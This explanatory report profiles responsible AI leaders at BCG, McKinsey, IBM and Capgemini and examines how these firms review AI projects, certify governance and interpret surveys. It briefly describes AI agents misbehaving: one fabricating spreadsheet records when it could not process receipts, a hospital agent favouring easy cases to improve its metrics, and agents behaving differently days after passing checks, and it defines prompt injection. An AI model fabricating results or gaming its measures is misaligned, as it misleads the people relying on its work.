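# Responsible AI leaders at McKinsey, BCG and other strategy consultancies

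## Who leads responsible AI at these firms and what the job involves

Large consulting firms advise companies and governments on adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and increasingly they build the systems too. Some of these firms have appointed people to see that this is done responsibly. Steven Mills is Chief AI Ethics Officer at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), several people share the work at McKinsey & Company, and Phaedra Boinodiris leads a responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting.

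Responsible AI (RAI) means the policies, roles, reviews and tests an organisation uses to keep its AI systems from causing harm or breaking its rules. Consultancies usually expect it to benefit the business as well. BCG's *What is Responsible AI?* defines it as developing and operating AI in line with an organisation's purpose and ethical values while "achieving transformative business impact". Responsible AI leaders at these firms spend a good deal of their public time arguing that a programme can both prevent harm and produce business results.

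Much of their recent work concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions and using tools, as well as producing text or predictions. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?*, by Kleppe, Mills and colleagues at BCG (2025), describes how such an agent works. It observes its surroundings, plans how to reach a goal, carries out the plan through other software, and repeats the cycle until it determines that it has reached the goal. A "co-pilot", the paper's word for much of the AI now in offices, waits for a person's prompt, and someone typically checks the final decision. The paper takes an example from researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, in which an agent told to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet could not process the data and made up plausible records, including restaurant names. The repeating cycle makes agents harder to approve, because an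 agent can pass every check on the day of release and behave quite differently a few days later. A single sign-off therefore gives less assurance than it would for ordinary software.

These jobs deal with how companies build and use AI. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and that work is not part of these jobs.

A responsible AI leader at a consultancy may oversee the firm's own AI, including whatever its staff build for clients, and may also sell clients advice on setting up their own programmes. The two jobs have different incentives, because internal oversight can cost the firm money by delaying or losing an assignment, while advice brings money in. Mills does both, according to *Steven Mills*, a short biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

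### Steven Mills and BCG's single named officer

Mills worked in forestry before moving into AI. According to BCG's profile, *Steven Mills*, he earned a bachelor's degree in wildlife and fisheries management at Frostburg State University and a master's in operations research and forest management planning at Pennsylvania State University. He then worked as a forest planning analyst at FORSight Resources before spending eight years at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its business with the US government. There he was Director of Machine Intelligence and ran Booz Allen Futures, a unit that studied where new technology meets social, environmental and geopolitical trends.

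Mills explained his turn to ethics in a 2022 DataIQ interview, *Steven Mills, Managing Director and Partner, Boston Consulting Group*. He had noticed that developers made many small decisions while building their algorithms, and that these added up to unintended and often bad effects on society. He also gave forestry some of the credit for how he does the job. It had taught him to look for second- and third-order effects, to deal with loggers, landowners and conservation groups who wanted different things, and to prefer solutions that work over ones that are perfect in theory.

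BCG created the post partly for commercial reasons. It was helping other companies with responsible AI, so it had to get its own practices right, according to Kay Firth-Butterfield in The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer* (2024). Firth-Butterfield is a barrister who by her own account became the world's first chief AI ethics officer in 2014, at a company named Lucid. Mills told her that the title, still uncommon, would quickly become standard. He also agreed with her that the work needs a senior executive with the stature and resources to advise the leadership team and change how the firm builds AI. BCG's published guidance gives clients much the same advice. The first of its six steps is to appoint an internal champion, such as a chief AI ethics officer, who brings the interested parties together and finds allies across the organisation. The advice may be right,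 but it is hard to separate from BCG's interest in selling responsible AI services.

BCG's *Unlocked Potential, Transformative Impact* (2026), the firm's sustainability report for 2025, gives the fullest public account of the duties. Mills oversees the responsible AI programme and leads its work around the world. He must also escalate risks to senior leadership "when necessary", up to the Audit and Risk Committee, whose members the board elects. A group of senior leaders, the Responsible AI Council, advises on projects and monitors them.

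In the same report, BCG says Mills has a duty to escalate but does not name a superior for him, though it gives reporting lines for related posts. The Chief Information Security Officer reports to the Chief Risk Officer and the Chief Information Officer, and the Data Protection Office reports to the Chief Risk Officer and the General Counsel. The closest Mills has to a named superior is Amyn Merchant, the Chief Risk Officer, whom BCG holds chiefly accountable for the chapter on responsible business, where the AI programme appears. Under BCG's general governance rules, an executive in Merchant's position can take a serious issue to the Audit and Risk Committee or the Executive Committee, and progress on the topic counts towards that executive's bonus. BCG does not explain how these rules fit with Mills's own route to the committee.

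Mills is also global leader of BCG's Center for Digital Government, where he guides the firm's digital work for public-sector clients. Kleppe and colleagues used that title for him in December 2025, and BCG still does. His CNAS biography, which is undated and probably older, lists him as a member of the center. Either way, he leads a practice and serves clients alongside his work as Chief AI Ethics Officer, which is not a full-time post.

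Much of the daily work therefore falls to colleagues. Michael Brent, a director on the Responsible AI team, described it in *Leaders in Responsible AI*, a series of profiles from the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit to which BCG belongs. The team follows a client project from first idea to delivery, looks for ways the system might harm people or the environment, and helps put safeguards in place. It works with data scientists, engineers, security and privacy staff, lawyers, compliance officers and senior leadership. One difficulty Brent singled out is that BCG builds AI in nearly every industry and in many countries, so one project may fall under several sets of rules. Brent compared the work to car safety, where better design and testing reduced injuries only in combination with standards, certification and driver training.

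Noah Broestl is Partner and Associate Director, Responsible AI. Anne Kleppe, a managing director and partner in Berlin, was lead author of the paper on agents and is one of the experts BCG offers to clients. Those experts also include the senior partners Jeanne Kwong Bickford and Tad Roselund, who are a grade above Mills.

### What Mills says about AI at work

Mills speaks often to the press, and reporters ask him about jobs as much as ethics. In October 2025, Kristen Parisi interviewed him for HR Brew, a newsletter for personnel managers, and Fortune republished the piece as *Using AI at work can lead to a 'virtuous cycle'* (Parisi, 2025). Parisi started from the finding that more than one in three American workers fear AI could displace them. Mills answered that this fear tends to fade with use. He said people try the tools, find them valuable and use them more, and report higher job satisfaction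 and better decisions.

He gave no figures for this in the published interview, and people who keep using a tool are disproportionately those who liked it, which weakens the claim. Higher satisfaction among keen users also does little to reassure workers who fear losing their jobs.

Mills advises teaching staff what the technology is bad at as well as what it is good at. He likes to show them "fabulous failures", cases where a system does something laughably silly, to make them careful without scaring them off. BCG tells its own employees that AI cannot do their work for them. They may use it to test and refine an argument, but the rule is to "own your work product at the end of the day". Mills said that before a big meeting he gives a model his slides and asks what a chief risk officer would want to know.

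Mills partly sided with employees on productivity targets. He said that if workers are not benefiting from AI, the firm has failed and should give them more training and support, not punish them. He advised leaders of small companies to decide together where they are comfortable using AI and where they are not, and to write it down, informally if they like. Two months later, Kleppe and colleagues gave chief executives similar advice, urging every company to settle its "no-go zones" for AI agents.

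### McKinsey's shared practice

McKinsey has no public counterpart to Mills. Its website lists 40 leaders of its AI and technology work, none of whom has responsible AI or AI trust in their title. The entry for Alexander Sukharevsky, a leader of the firm's AI division, QuantumBlack, comes closest, with a phrase about helping organisations improve "through the responsible use of AI and technology". The people who speak for McKinsey on the subject are not on the list and work in different parts of the firm.

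McKinsey calls the client side of this work AI trust, its term for the confidence that customers, staff and others have in an organisation's AI. Responsible AI practices are meant to earn that confidence. Medha Bankhwal, an associate partner, co-founded the practice. Before McKinsey she worked at Google and co-founded a non-profit for digital learning. She also co-leads discussion forums on AI safety for policy and technology specialists. She appeared with Michael Chui, a senior fellow at QuantumBlack who studies the economic effects of new technology, in *Medha Bankhwal and Michael Chui* (2025), an episode of Kevin Werbach's podcast The Road to Accountable AI. They said McKinsey had moved from advising on AI strategy to building AI for clients, and that trust was now part of those assignments throughout.

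Cécile Prinsen co-leads McKinsey's AI Trust service line in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to *Cécile Prinsen*, her speaker biography for the Responsible AI Summit in September 2025. She is an expert associate partner with more than twelve years in banking and risk management, and also leads work on data and technology risk for financial institutions. She usually works with banks' chief risk officers and chief data officers. At the summit she joined a panel on whether a global organisation should govern AI centrally or leave it to its individual parts, as McKinsey appears from the outside to do.

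Roger Roberts and Gabriel Morgan Asaftei helped write McKinsey's research on AI trust. The subject seems to be one of several interests for Roberts. His McKinsey profile, *Roger Roberts*, does not mention it and describes him as an expert partner in the San Francisco Bay Area who advises retail, consumer and technology companies on technology strategy. He helped found the firm's information technology practice on the West Coast in 1998 and was an associate at BCG before joining McKinsey.

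Another group, the Technology & Data Risk function, oversees McKinsey's own use of AI. In an undated notice, *Responsible AI Governance Lead, Tech and Data Risk*, the firm advertised for someone to run this oversight day to day. The lead would write the firm's AI policies and update them as laws change, manage the team that assesses the risks of AI systems, audit models and data regularly, and train staff. The duties did not include selling to clients. McKinsey wanted at least seven years' experience in risk or governance and skill in testing AI models. The post reported to the Associate Director of Strategic Programs in the same function.

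### IBM Consulting and Capgemini

Phaedra Boinodiris leads IBM Consulting's Responsible AI Practice, which she co-founded. Her title for this job is Global Leader for Trustworthy AI in IBM's *Phaedra Boinodiris* and Global Leader for Responsible AI in KMWorld's *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a speaker's page from a knowledge management conference. The practice aims to help organisations "do the right AI and do AI right", an IBM slogan that gives equal weight to choosing the right projects and carrying them out well.

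She has worked to widen access to technology since 1999, and one of her honours comes from the games industry. She wrote the book *AI for the Rest of Us* and co-founded the Future World Alliance, a charity that develops teaching on AI ethics for schools. In 2025 she joined the North Carolina governor's AI leadership council. She is much more of a public educator than Mills. Neither biography lists a role for her in checking IBM's own systems.

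Anne Lebel is Chief Human Resources and Ethics Officer at Capgemini, the French technology and consulting group. Her title is much broader than AI.

### Who can stop a project

It is hard to judge how much power responsible AI leaders have from their titles. Ravit Dotan, who advises companies on AI ethics, argued on The Road to Accountable AI that businesses tend to move the subject into separate teams and then deny them power and resources. Trey Causey, another guest, pointed to a conflict between business goals and the aims of such teams. Their successes are often invisible because the harm never happened, while everyone can see their failures. Both guests were speaking of companies in general. At a consultancy, the practical test of these leaders' power is whether they can turn down paying work.

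BCG comes closest to saying whether Mills can refuse a project. Its policy requires extra scrutiny and approval for high-risk projects, such as those with large effects on society, and BCG reports that the responsible AI team evaluates them with input from the council. Mills told Parisi that the review starts by asking whether the firm is comfortable using AI in that way at all, so refusal is at least a possible outcome. BCG's *AI Code of Conduct* (2022) goes further, stating that the firm declines projects that conflict with its values and that teams have clear routes for taking a problem to firm leadership. BCG does not say whose approval a high-risk project needs. Mills can probably raise concerns and make recommendations while more senior people decide, since an officer who could refuse a project alone would have less need of a duty to escalate. This is an inference, and the firm's internal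 rules may give him more authority.

One advantage of McKinsey's arrangement over BCG's is that the person who audits the firm's AI does not also have to sell advice about AI, which avoids the conflict in Mills's position. But McKinsey's governance lead reports to an associate director, and so ranks well below the senior executive that Mills and Firth-Butterfield had in mind. The lead designs the process and runs the assessments, but the advertisement does not list approving or refusing projects among the duties. If a partner with a valuable client objected to a bad assessment, the lead would need the support of someone more senior, whom the advertisement does not identify.

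Boinodiris's position is harder to judge because her published role concerns clients' use of AI, and neither IBM nor KMWorld mentions any authority over IBM's own assignments. She also faces a pressure that Mills and Bankhwal feel less, because IBM sells AI software as well as advice. A consultant in her practice who tells a client to drop a system may be recommending against an IBM product.

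## How the firms review the AI they build and use

BCG has published enough for an outsider to outline how it reviews a project. Suppose a bank hires the firm to build an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans, summarising each applicant's finances and proposing terms. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026), an article for BCG's clients, gives such an assistant as an example of a system that needs thorough expert review. BCG does not say how its own policy would classify the assistant, but software that influences who gets a loan, and on what terms, would probably count as high-risk.

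### A project's path through BCG

The first step is an early risk assessment, which checks that the project fits the firm's values. BCG described this step in its AI Code of Conduct in 2022, along with RATE.ai, an impact assessment that helps product managers find and deal with risks. Officers in charge of product teams had to treat AI as a separate risk category. BCG's Delivery Excellence programme added "independent oversight", which seems to mean independent of the project team rather than of BCG.

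The review group then had ten people from engineering, security, compliance and other fields, according to Enderle's *BCG and the Path to Ethical AI* (2022), an article based on a conversation with Mills. They worked from 30 internal standards, for which BCG had consulted the ethical guidelines of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. BCG's AI practice had 1,500 people at the time, so the group could hardly have examined everything. It reviewed nearly all high-risk projects and occasionally sampled low-risk ones.

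BCG's Responsible AI Policy, part of its Code of Client Service, now determines which projects are high-risk. BCG's sustainability report does not list all the high-risk areas. If the bank's assistant falls into one of them, the responsible AI team must evaluate it.

Mills outlined this evaluation to Parisi. Once the firm has decided that it is comfortable using AI for the purpose, the reviewers identify what could go wrong. For example, the system might give a false answer or nudge users towards a bad decision. It might also treat groups unfairly, and Mills mentioned bias between urban and rural users and against legally protected groups. For the loan assistant, the risks would presumably include invented figures in a financial summary and harsher terms for rural businesses. The team then decides how much of each risk it will accept.

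The Responsible AI Council helps the team identify risks and choose safeguards before the project begins, and later checks whether the safeguards still work.

The next step is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave before release. BCG's red team tests both internal and client products, by hand and with automated tools (the firm has released its own toolkit, ARTKIT). Enderle reported in 2022 that BCG tested its systems in a secure sandbox but had not yet built fully simulated environments for them. By 2025 the team had a repeatable method for testing both generative AI and agents, and data scientists and engineers were rotating through it to learn the work. BCG says the testing has "significantly improved final performance" but gives no example or measurement.

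High-risk projects must also have guardrails, the limits and checks that keep a system within its intended use. BCG does not list its guardrails. For the credit assistant, Mills and colleagues recommend that reviewers test and document the system, show how it protects customers' data, define guardrails, and set out how to correct wrong recommendations.

The newest part of the process is DEX, short for digital excellence, which BCG introduced across the firm in 2025. It gives project teams a single point of contact for all the functions that deal with digital risk. DEX and the compliance function also keep a central inventory of AI systems and their risk assessments, partly to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. If someone discovers a weakness in a model, even long after its approval, the firm can use the inventory to look up which projects depend on it. Mills and colleagues also point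 out this advantage to clients.

Clients do much of the monitoring once a system is in use. In its 2022 code, BCG accepted that its obligations continue after deployment, since data changes and software gets updated, but the help it offered was to support "our clients' monitoring regimes". For the loan assistant, that would leave the bank to notice most problems. This division of labour matters more for agents, whose behaviour can change within days of release.

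The initial classification matters because a project that looks harmless may never reach the expert reviewers. Mills and colleagues advise clients to have the team proposing a system fill in a short online form. Software then assigns the request to one of four tiers based on its risk, its novelty and whether proven guardrails exist. At least 75% of requests could go through a self-service tier within hours, without waiting for approval. Up to 20% would get a quick check lasting days, and between 5% and 15% would get a full review by experts from several departments. The last tier is for uses that the company prohibits, such as an agent that can start customer transactions without human approval, runs on a newly adopted model and draws on outside data.

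The case for sorting projects this way is that uniform reviews waste experts' time on trivial requests and tempt impatient teams to bypass the process, which leaves the company with unapproved "shadow AI". But the people filling in the form want their project to go ahead, so they may unintentionally describe it too favourably. In the self-service tier, no reviewer has to read their answers before work starts. Sampling low-risk projects, as BCG did in 2022, would catch some of these mistakes. BCG does not say whether it still samples them, or whether it follows the four-tier scheme itself.

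### BCG's results for 2025

BCG reports that it met all three targets it set for the programme in 2025. The responsible AI team reviewed every high-risk generative AI project and evaluated every high-risk generative AI product in development, and all high-risk cases had guardrails. BCG also reviewed every request for access to high-risk generative and agentic tools and increased the red team's headcount by 50%.

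These percentages are hard to interpret because BCG does not say how many projects they cover, or how many the reviewers changed or refused. A team that approved every project unchanged would also score 100%. A risky project wrongly classified as safe would not be counted, so it would not lower the score. Two of the targets apply only to generative AI, which excludes older systems such as statistical models that score loan applicants. The red team's 50% growth is also hard to interpret without a starting number, since an increase from four people to six would be 50%.

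The figures also show little change in coverage since 2022, when Enderle reported nearly complete review of high-risk projects. BCG has probably had to review many more systems to stay at that level, but only the missing totals could confirm this. BCG also withholds the number of projects it has rejected, which would be the best public evidence that its reviewers can stop paid work. Client confidentiality does not explain this omission, though it is a good reason not to name the projects.

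Outside auditors do not appear to have checked any of these results. BCG hires auditors to give "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit, on selected figures in its sustainability report. It marks those figures with a symbol, which appears beside emissions and energy data but not beside the AI targets. BCG also has an internal audit team that evaluates its risk management in general, but in its chapter on responsible AI, the firm mentions no audit of the AI reviews.

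In 2022 BCG promised that the Responsible AI Council would produce an annual report on the programme. BCG did not promise to publish the report and does not seem to have published one. On its public responsible AI page, BCG directs readers to the code of conduct and lists no annual report. The council may write one for internal use. The four pages on AI in the sustainability report cover similar topics, but BCG does not present them as the council's work.

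Clients may see more, because the code commits BCG to showing them the results of its impact assessments and documentation of each product's risks and safeguards. The bank in the example could therefore ask for the evidence on its own assistant, though the public cannot.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The main outside check that BCG cites is its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO (2023) describes an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. The organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results, makes corrections and repeats the cycle.

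The standard covers a firm's management system "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", in ISO's words. At BCG, an auditor could confirm that the firm has a procedure for testing high-risk systems and look for records that staff followed it. The certificate would not show that the bank's assistant summarises accounts correctly or treats applicants fairly. Certification also applies only "within its defined scope", according to KPMG (2026), whose Canadian firm holds the certificate, so a reader needs to know which activities the scope includes.

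BCG (2026) made a broader claim when it announced its certificate in January, telling clients they could have confidence that "all of BCG's AI engagements meet globally recognized governance and risk standards". This may be true in a narrow sense, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a governance standard and BCG may have had all its client work certified. But BCG did not state the certificate's scope in the announcement, so clients cannot tell. Auditors of management systems also generally work from samples, so they are unlikely to have examined every assignment. A bank that wants to know whether its loan assistant works still needs test results for that assistant.

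Some certificates cover individual products. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that its US firm had obtained one, AIUC-1, for aIQ Capture, an agentic AI platform. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for made-up answers and for prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a text hijack the system. The US firm already held ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it evidently saw some value in testing the product as well.

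According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, suggests that this is because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the law is concerned with harm to individuals. In the loan example, a management system could handle the bank's main risk, that loans aren't repaid, and still neglect the applicant's risk of being unfairly refused.

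BCG's announcement does not name the certifier either. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other organisations, some of which are vetted by national accreditation bodies. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that the certifier BSI had obtained British and Dutch accreditation to certify against this standard, while a rush of firms into AI auditing was raising fears of a "wild west". BSI benefits from that fear, but clients could still put more trust in BCG's certificate if they knew who had issued it and whether an accreditation body had vetted the issuer.

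BCG also called itself "the only premium consulting firm" with the certification, and repeated the claim in June 2026. Other consultancies had certificates by the January announcement. KPMG (2025) announced one for its US firm on November 18, 2025, and KPMG (2025) announced another in December for KPMG International, its global entity. KPMG's member firms in Australia, Spain and India already had theirs.

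Whether BCG's claim is true therefore depends on what "premium" means, and BCG does not define it. If it means the few elite strategy firms, such as McKinsey and Bain, KPMG's certificates do not disprove the claim, because KPMG is best known as an accounting firm. But KPMG also advises companies on AI, so a client choosing an adviser would have little reason to exclude it.

### McKinsey, IBM and Capgemini

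McKinsey publishes ten principles for the responsible use of AI and says it will keep updating them. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Concern | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and safety | Accurate and reliable; safe and ethical; secure and resilient | "Industry-leading" accuracy, priority for human life, health, property and the environment, and protection against cyberattacks |
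| Human control | Accountable and transparent; fair and human-centric; interpretable and documented | Named oversight throughout a system's life, safeguards against unfair discrimination, and records of design decisions |
| Data and suppliers | Privacy-enhanced and data governed; vendor and partner selection | Care with personal data, confidential information and intellectual property, and continuing checks on outside suppliers |
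| After release | Ongoing monitoring; continuous learning and development | Regular evaluation, user feedback and education, and compliance audits |

McKinsey's principles cover much the same risks as BCG's code, and two of them give useful detail about suppliers and monitoring. But McKinsey does not say in them who decides whether a system complies, or what happens to one that does not. Some of the principles would also be hard to enforce as written. For instance, "industry-leading" accuracy means little for a custom-built tool with no competitors, and even the best system available may be too inaccurate for loan decisions.

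The Technology & Data Risk function is most likely to enforce McKinsey's principles, and its governance lead would carry out the kind of regular audits that the tenth principle calls for. The principles do not commit McKinsey to publishing the findings.

In March 2026 a researcher found a flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI assistant, that could have exposed large numbers of files and chat records, according to Consultancy.uk's *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files* (2026). McKinsey (2026) replied that it had fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. McKinsey deserves credit for the quick repair, but Lilli had been in use since 2023 and the warning came from outside the firm.

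IBM has an AI ethics board. Such a board can settle a dispute over a project if the company lets it overrule the people selling the work. Capgemini has a code of ethics for AI, which has no effect until someone applies it to a project. As with McKinsey's principles, the question is who does that and what they can refuse.

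## The frameworks they sell and the research they publish

BCG sells its clients arrangements much like its own. Its framework for a responsible AI programme has five pillars: strategy, governance, key processes, technology and tools, and culture. Under strategy, a company decides which principles to follow and how strict its guardrails should be. Governance covers who oversees the programme and how staff escalate problems, and BCG recommends a council of leaders from across the company, like its own. Under key processes, the company builds checks into product development. The tools include code libraries and technical playbooks, and under culture, the company encourages staff to ask questions and speak up.

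### What a BCG client receives

BCG gives the example of a major US financial services firm that was adopting generative AI quickly. The firm received a method for assessing the risks of its AI systems and sorting them into tiers, a governance structure, a set of roles and guidelines for users and developers, and a framework for testing for bias. These are procedures for the firm's own staff to apply, and most belong to the governance and processes pillars. BCG lists nothing specific for culture, which is hard to deliver as a document.

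BCG says this work enabled the client to manage its AI risks effectively, but gives no evidence. Useful evidence would include how many systems were placed in the top tier, or whether the bias tests ever found a problem.

BCG's consultants can also use ARTKIT, the firm's open-source red-teaming toolkit, which tests generative AI for five qualities. The examples below apply each quality to the bank's loan assistant from the previous section.

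| Quality | What testers look for | Example for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | The system consistently does its job | It summarises an applicant's accounts correctly |
| Safety | It prevents harmful or offensive outputs | It does not insult an applicant in a memo |
| Equality | It serves different groups equally well | Its memos are as accurate for rural businesses as for urban ones |
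| Security | It protects data and systems from attackers | It does not reveal another customer's finances |
| Compliance | It follows laws, policies and ethical standards | The terms it proposes respect fair-lending rules |

Anyone can inspect ARTKIT's code, so outsiders can check it more easily than the rest of BCG's method. But the team running the tests chooses them and decides what counts as a pass. Compliance is probably the hardest quality to test automatically, because lawyers can disagree about whether a loan decision broke the rules.

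### McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Model

McKinsey's framework gives each organisation a maturity score for how developed its responsible AI practices are. The current model has five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and agentic AI governance and controls. McKinsey added the last in 2026 because a company using agents has to worry about systems taking wrong actions as well as saying wrong things.

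In the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the four levels, an organisation at level 1 has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them. At level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, so the typical organisation was still integrating its practices. Only about a third reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or the control of agents.

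The increase from 2.0 to 2.3 may be real, but the two surveys differ. The earlier one, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries and scored them on four dimensions. A different mix of companies could move the average by a few tenths. In the earlier survey, for example, the average was 2.5 in India and 2.4 in the United States.

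Respondents also rate their own organisations, and they may be too generous. In an earlier survey by BCG's data science unit, BCG GAMMA, 55% of respondents overestimated the maturity of their responsible AI programmes, according to BizTechReports.

### Do ownership and spending pay off?

In McKinsey's 2026 results, organisations that gave someone clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly a specialised governance role or an internal audit or ethics team, scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. Organisations that invested $25 million or more in responsible AI also scored higher, and were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by more than 5%.

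The ownership result is plausible, since work tends not to get done when nobody is responsible for it. But most people would consider naming an owner part of mature governance, which is one of the five dimensions, so some of the gap between 1.8 and 2.6 may come from the way McKinsey builds the score. A company that takes responsible AI seriously is also likely to appoint someone and improve its practices at about the same time, so the appointment may not have caused the improvement.

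A bigger problem with the spending result is that company size could explain it. A global bank can afford $25 million more easily than a regional furniture chain can, and the bank's regulators made it build a risk department long before it used generative AI. The bank also has more data and engineers to help it profit from AI. It would probably score higher and earn more from AI than the furniture chain even if it wasted the whole $25 million. McKinsey does not mention adjusting for company size. A better test would follow the same companies for several years to see whether scores and profits rise after spending does.

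McKinsey concludes that this investment is "not a tax on innovation" and that it enables lasting value. The firm reasonably argues that a company that can control its agents should be able to deploy more of them and earn more from them, since nearly two-thirds of its respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents at scale. The benefits that investing companies reported most often in the earlier survey were improved efficiency and lower costs (42%) and greater consumer trust (34%), while 22% reported fewer AI incidents. These answers go further than a correlation because respondents are judging the effects of the spending. But many of them are responsible for the spending or the programme, so they have a reason to think it worked.

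A year earlier, McKinsey wrote more cautiously that the correlation suggested that "increased investment may help advance RAI maturity". The newer evidence adds reported profits but is of the same kind, so it does not justify the stronger wording. Spending probably helps some companies, but a company can't use the survey to work out how much to spend or what it would get in return.

### How common are AI incidents?

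About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported an AI-related incident, much the same as the year before. McKinsey says confidence in how organisations respond has declined, and notes that almost 60% of respondents with incidents rated the response as satisfactory or worse. It is odd to treat "satisfactory" as a negative rating, and the sample is small, since 8% of 500 is about 40 organisations.

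Other surveys give a very different picture. *Human by Design* (2026), from the certifier BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI "failure" in the last year. The two firms are probably counting different things. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has failed, but few managers would record that as an incident.

Many companies would also have trouble counting their AI incidents. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which only 2% of large companies reported keeping a log of AI incidents in 2022. That share has probably grown, but a company without a log relies on the memory of whoever fills in the questionnaire. The low incident rate McKinsey reports, 8%, could therefore reflect either good controls or poor detection.

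McKinsey's data also reaches readers through Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 and that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The growth in roles comes from McKinsey's survey, as the privacy and AI governance association IAPP points out. Readers who find such a figure in both McKinsey's research and the AI Index therefore have only one source for it.

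### BCG's research with MIT Sloan Management Review

BCG does its best-known research on responsible AI with MIT Sloan Management Review, and Mills is one of the authors. The project combines a survey of executives with a panel of outside experts, who respond to a statement and explain their answers.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers measured maturity in the 2023 survey by asking what an organisation's programme included, how widely the organisation had adopted it, and what the respondent personally regarded as part of responsible AI. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort similar answers into three groups and called the most mature group "Leaders". Respondents did not have to place themselves on a scale, but their personal opinions affected the result, so two executives at the same company could put it in different groups.

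The panel is more useful for seeing where experts disagree. In 2025, BCG and the journal asked its 30 members whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, the ability to give people a clear reason for an AI system's decision. *AI Explainability*, Data Privacy Brasil's reprint of the article, reports that 77% disagreed. Their main argument was that a person who can't see why a system reached its conclusion can only rubber-stamp it. At the bank, a loan officer who receives a recommendation to refuse an application, with no reasons given, has little to check.

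Some panellists doubted explainability. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called it "a fallacy", because the most advanced systems have become too complex to explain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that strong oversight and expertise have to substitute for explanations where none are possible. This seems right, but it doesn't solve the loan officer's original problem.

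One helpful recommendation in the article is for companies to compare how often people reject an AI system's output in practice with how often they did so in testing. If loan officers rejected one memo in ten during the trial and now reject one in five hundred, they may have stopped reading them.

The 77% represents about 23 people chosen by the organisers, so it summarises informed opinion but can't show what most experts think. The same caution applies to the 2026 panel, in which nearly 80% agreed that responsible AI should cover effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*.

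### Three old figures on BCG's website

In August 2026, BCG still stated on its responsible AI page that 55% of AI-related failures stem from third-party AI tools, that 78% of organisations use such tools, and that 20% of those organisations fail to evaluate the risks. It gave no date or source beside the figures.

These figures come from the spring 2023 survey with MIT Sloan Management Review. That June, BCG (2023) announced the results, which were based on 1,240 respondents from organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The survey took place months after ChatGPT appeared and well before companies began adopting AI agents in large numbers. The figures may have been accurate then, but they are poor evidence about companies in 2026.

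The meaning of these figures has also shifted. According to the 2023 announcement, 78% of organisations were "highly reliant" on third-party AI, which is a stronger claim than that they used it, and 20% did not evaluate its risks at all. A few months later, Tech Newsday's *MIT Sloan blames third-party AI tools for 55% of AI failures* (2023) reversed the second figure, reporting that only 20% had evaluated the risks.

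The 55% of failures that involved third-party tools is the easiest figure to misread. It does not show that bought tools are more dangerous than tools a company builds itself, because 53% of the organisations in the survey had no AI of their own, so all their failures had to involve third-party tools. Given how common these tools were, 55% is not obviously a high share.

In the same survey, organisations that used seven different methods to evaluate third-party tools, such as vendor audits and product reviews, were more than twice as likely to uncover lapses as those that used three (51% against 24%). If using more methods uncovers more lapses, a company that improves its checks should expect its count of known failures to rise at first, which is another reason not to take comfort from a low incident rate.

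### BCG's paper on agents

In their December 2025 paper, Kleppe and colleagues apply BCG's thinking to agentic AI and trace the new risks to four properties of agents. An agent keeps something like a memory, which an attacker or a bad data source can corrupt. It makes its own plans, so it may pursue the wrong target. It can act on other systems, and may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. It also keeps adjusting its behaviour after release.

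In one of their examples, a hospital agent told to move patients through quickly might put easy cases ahead of urgent ones because that improves its numbers. Several insurers' pricing agents could also make prices swing across the whole industry by reacting to the same economic data at once, even though each agent is working as designed.

Companies should first ask whether they need an agent at all, according to Kleppe and colleagues. In some cases, they write, simpler AI can deliver 95% of the benefit. This is good advice from a firm that earns money by building agents, though the authors give no source for the figure. For companies that go ahead, they recommend four things:

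- a list of agent-specific risks that fits into the company's existing risk management
- test environments in which several agents interact, since testing one agent alone would miss the problems they cause together
- constant monitoring, which the authors consider the most important step, with clear rules for what happens when an agent goes out of bounds
- a plan for people to take over if the company has to switch agents off

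The paper also usefully warns that a company may review an agent carefully when it can only draft emails, then let it send them and later issue refunds without ever repeating the full review.

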